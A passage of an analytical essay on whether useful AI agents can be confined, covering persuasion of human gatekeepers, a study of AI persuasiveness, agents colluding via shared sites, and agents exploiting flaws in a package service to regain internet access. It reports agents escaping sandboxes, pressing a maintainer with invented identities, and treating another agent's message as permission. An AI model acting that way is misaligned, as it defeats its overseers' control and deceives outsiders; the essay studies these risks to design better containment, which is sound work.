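Everyone who receives the agent's messages can do things that the agent can't. Suppose a clerk at Alder Paper can change the delivery address on an order, and Dana's agent can write to the clerk. If the clerk changes the address because the agent asked, the agent has gained authority over the order without having permission to change it directly. The clerk is then acting as Alice did when she read a file for Bob, or as a confused deputy if the agent gave a false reason.

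A bound calculated from the graph alone would have to include everything the clerk is able to do. Any tighter bound depends on how the clerk behaves. An analyst could get a tighter bound for the revocable forwarder by reading a few lines of code, but nobody can read a person's rules this way. The assumption that people who hold rights will not use them for the agent fails here.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how well AI systems persuade people. The study, first released in June, comprises four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change with that of participants who had chatted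 about a neutral subject. The AI systems came out ahead of every group of human persuaders:

| Human persuaders | Change produced by the humans | Further change produced by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Leading competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

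The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, spent about eight hours preparing and could win bonuses. Some of them then had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have written in their place. Those debaters improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and remained 4.1 points behind the AI system.

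The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. They first talked to the model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the model increased the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

The AI systems seem to have gained their lead by giving more information. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Dana's gateway could impose the same limits, but her agent might still persuade as well as a coached champion.

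The participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the change produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about political opinions but less so about limits on an agent's rights, because an agent needs to persuade a clerk for only a minute to get a delivery address changed.

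However, changing an opinion or giving away part of a small bonus breaks no rule, and the study did not test whether people would grant access they had been told to refuse. Its participants had also volunteered for online research. Hackenburg and colleagues note that an AI system must reach people before it can persuade them, and that authentication and verification systems restrict its access to many platforms.

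In one case from the AISI tests, the person had a reason to refuse. A maintainer of the public software project examined the agent's proposed change and rejected it, although the agent used invented identities to press for approval. AISI writes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

If one person refuses a request, an agent can ask many others. Even if each person is unlikely to agree, the chance that someone does grows with each request, just as repeated attempts make it more likely that a bad request gets past a filter that catches most of them.

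Dana can restore a firm limit on her side by restricting whom the agent may write to and what it may send, for example by allowing only order forms with fixed fields. The outsider can also restore one by removing the clerk's discretion, though again it has to choose to do so. If Alder's software changes a delivery address only after a customer has logged in and confirmed the change, the clerk cannot make an exception for a persuasive stranger.

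### Other agents

The proofs about groups in the access graph assume that the groups start out separate. OpenAI intended its agents to be separate, but they all used the same package service, which could carry messages between them. A graph that included those messages would have put the agents in a single group for data exchange.

Two agents can also communicate through any outside site where both can read and write, even if their owners run them on separate machines and have never heard of each other. In AISI's tests, an agent left public messages on a software-sharing site offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Agents in later runs found and used them.

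Agents that communicate can have more authority together than the sum of what each has alone. Let *C*(*R*) be everything that an agent can eventually do with the rights *R*, including help from outsiders. For two agents that can exchange data and act for each other,

*C*(*R*₁) ∪ *C*(*R*₂) ⊆ *C*(*R*₁ ∪ *R*₂),

and the right side may be much larger. Suppose one agent may pay any company but can reach only the bank's website, while another can reach a hosting company but has no money. Neither can rent a computer alone. If the second agent opens an account and sends the first a payment reference, they can rent one together. METR found a similar effect in knowledge and labour, since OpenAI's agents reached milestones that none could have achieved by itself.

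Messages between agents can also influence their decisions. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated because Hugging Face was outside its task, then continued after another agent posted an instruction to go ahead. The agent treated this as permission, although the message gave it no authority. Messages also discouraged action, as when one agent proposed e-mailing a dataset's owner to request access and another told it not to. Some agents refused to take part in the attack at all, though no limit in the base system required them to.

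Restoring the assumption requires the operator to give each agent its own copy of any service it uses, erase that copy afterwards, and prevent agents from sharing any outside site where they can both read and write. If agents must share a site, the owner can still calculate a bound, but only for all the agents together.

### Faults in the enforcing software

The last route breaks the assumption that the limits are enforced correctly. OpenAI's package service stood between the agents and the internet and had its own internet access so that it could fetch software. It was therefore part of the base system. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to reach the internet.

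Patching a known flaw restores the assumption only until somebody finds another flaw. OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage in early July and blocked the routes it knew about. By 8 July, the agents had regained internet access by another route. When 1,200 agents share their discoveries, they can find flaws within days that a single tester might miss for years.

A second barrier helps when the first one fails. OpenAI is now changing its network so that breaking into one service does not by itself give access to the internet. Two barriers are much stronger than one if their faults are unrelated, but if both run the same software, a single flaw may open both.

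Reducing the amount of code that has to be correct also helps. The seL4 kernel was small enough to verify, but much more has to be correct in a package service with internet access and users who do not trust one another.

### What the measures cost

Dana can apply four of these measures herself, but identity checks depend on outsiders, and patching depends partly on the software's makers. Most of the measures would take away some of her agent's work:

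| Measure | Who has to apply it | What Dana's agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed destinations | Dana | look for a new supplier |
| No right to pay | Dana | pay Alder's invoice |
| Fixed recipients and order forms | Dana | answer a customer's complaint in its own words |
| Identity checks | every outsider that grants rights | sign up for a service without Dana |
| Separate services for each agent | Dana | work with a customer's agent |
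| Patching | the software's makers, and Dana | nothing |

With all of these measures in place, the agent could still sort her mail, check invoices against orders, and fill in an order form for Alder. That may be enough for some firms, but others want an agent for the work that the measures rule out.

### Bad confinement or impossible confinement?

One reading of the 2026 incidents is that people built the confinement badly and can build it better. Anthropic's network path was open, and Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the models' disposition to do what their developers intend). An internal team at OpenAI had seen disallowed internet access and messages between agents in late May, but OpenAI did not respond adequately. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before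 the breach of Hugging Face, though it made that estimate after the event, when it knew what to look for.

This reading has strong support, because none of the tests required the agents to deal with strangers. A hacking exercise can run on a closed network with the necessary tools already installed. AISI allowed open access because it wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could achieve, but it now requires a justification for internet access in each evaluation.

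The oldest and newest Anthropic models in the incidents both recognised that they had reached real systems, but only the newest stopped. OpenAI attributes its incident partly to misaligned behaviour that training had reinforced. The company found that the same model was more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when it ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT.

A hundredfold reduction in breakout attempts is valuable, but it lowers their rate without setting a bound. If, hypothetically, one agent in 20 would have tried to break out before the change, one in 2,000 would try afterwards. METR reports that OpenAI's experiment launched tens of thousands of agents. Among 20,000 agents, about ten would still try, and one success could be enough if the agents share it.

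The other reading is that a useful agent in an open system cannot be confined in the strict sense. Part of this claim needs no experiment. If an agent may send free text to somebody who holds a right, no proof about the agent's base system can rule out that this person will use the right on the agent's behalf, unless it also assumes something about the person. Miller and Shapiro likewise do not claim to confine information or authority that the owner gives to a program that started outside her control. If the owner admits such a program, it becomes another device with unknown connections to the outside world.

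The claim holds for agents that write freely to people their owner did not choose, but not for all useful agents. An agent that edits code on a closed network can be confined as strictly as the base system allows. An agent that sends fixed forms to three known suppliers can cause only the suppliers' responses to those forms, which a contract may specify. The more of an agent's value comes from writing freely to people its owner did not choose, the less a proof about its rights can show about its effects.

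According to Hindustan Times, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI developers in November 2026 how people can keep power forever over systems more powerful than themselves. Qinghua Lu, a member of a United Nations scientific panel on AI, wants assurance that covers both the AI system and the system around it. Lu's proposal fits the OpenAI case, where both failed, but it does not specify how much assurance each can provide.

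### What evidence would separate the two readings

The first reading is hard to refute if people apply it only after a breach, because every breach reveals some flaw. A fair test would set the standard beforehand. Independent engineers would examine a confined system and agree that it was well built, and its operators would then run capable agents inside it on tasks that need nothing from outside.

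If no agent escapes in *n* independent runs, the true escape rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Showing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 runs without an escape. The runs must be separate, because agents that can exchange notes are in effect making one large attempt. The results also depend on the model. In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, while five of the seven models took none. If strong agents kept escaping from systems that experts had approved, it would mean that nobody knows how to build a system that contains them.

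To test the other reading, researchers would need tasks that require outsiders, such as finding a new supplier and agreeing a price. They could add the measures from Dana's table one at a time, and record how many tasks the agents complete and which outside rights they gain. If some combination kept most of the work and prevented any unapproved gain over thousands of runs, that result would count against the claim for that kind of task. The outsiders would have to consent or be simulated. But Anthropic's agents mistook real systems for parts of a simulation, and AISI can't yet say when its agents understood that they were acting on the real world, so behaviour in a simulation may not show what an agent does outside one.

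Persuasion needs a separate experiment. A company's help-desk staff could agree to work under ordinary rules for several months while AI systems and human testers sometimes asked them for access that the rules forbid. The share of requests they granted would show how far Hackenburg and colleagues' results extend to people with a reason to refuse. Even if they granted none of 300 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent.
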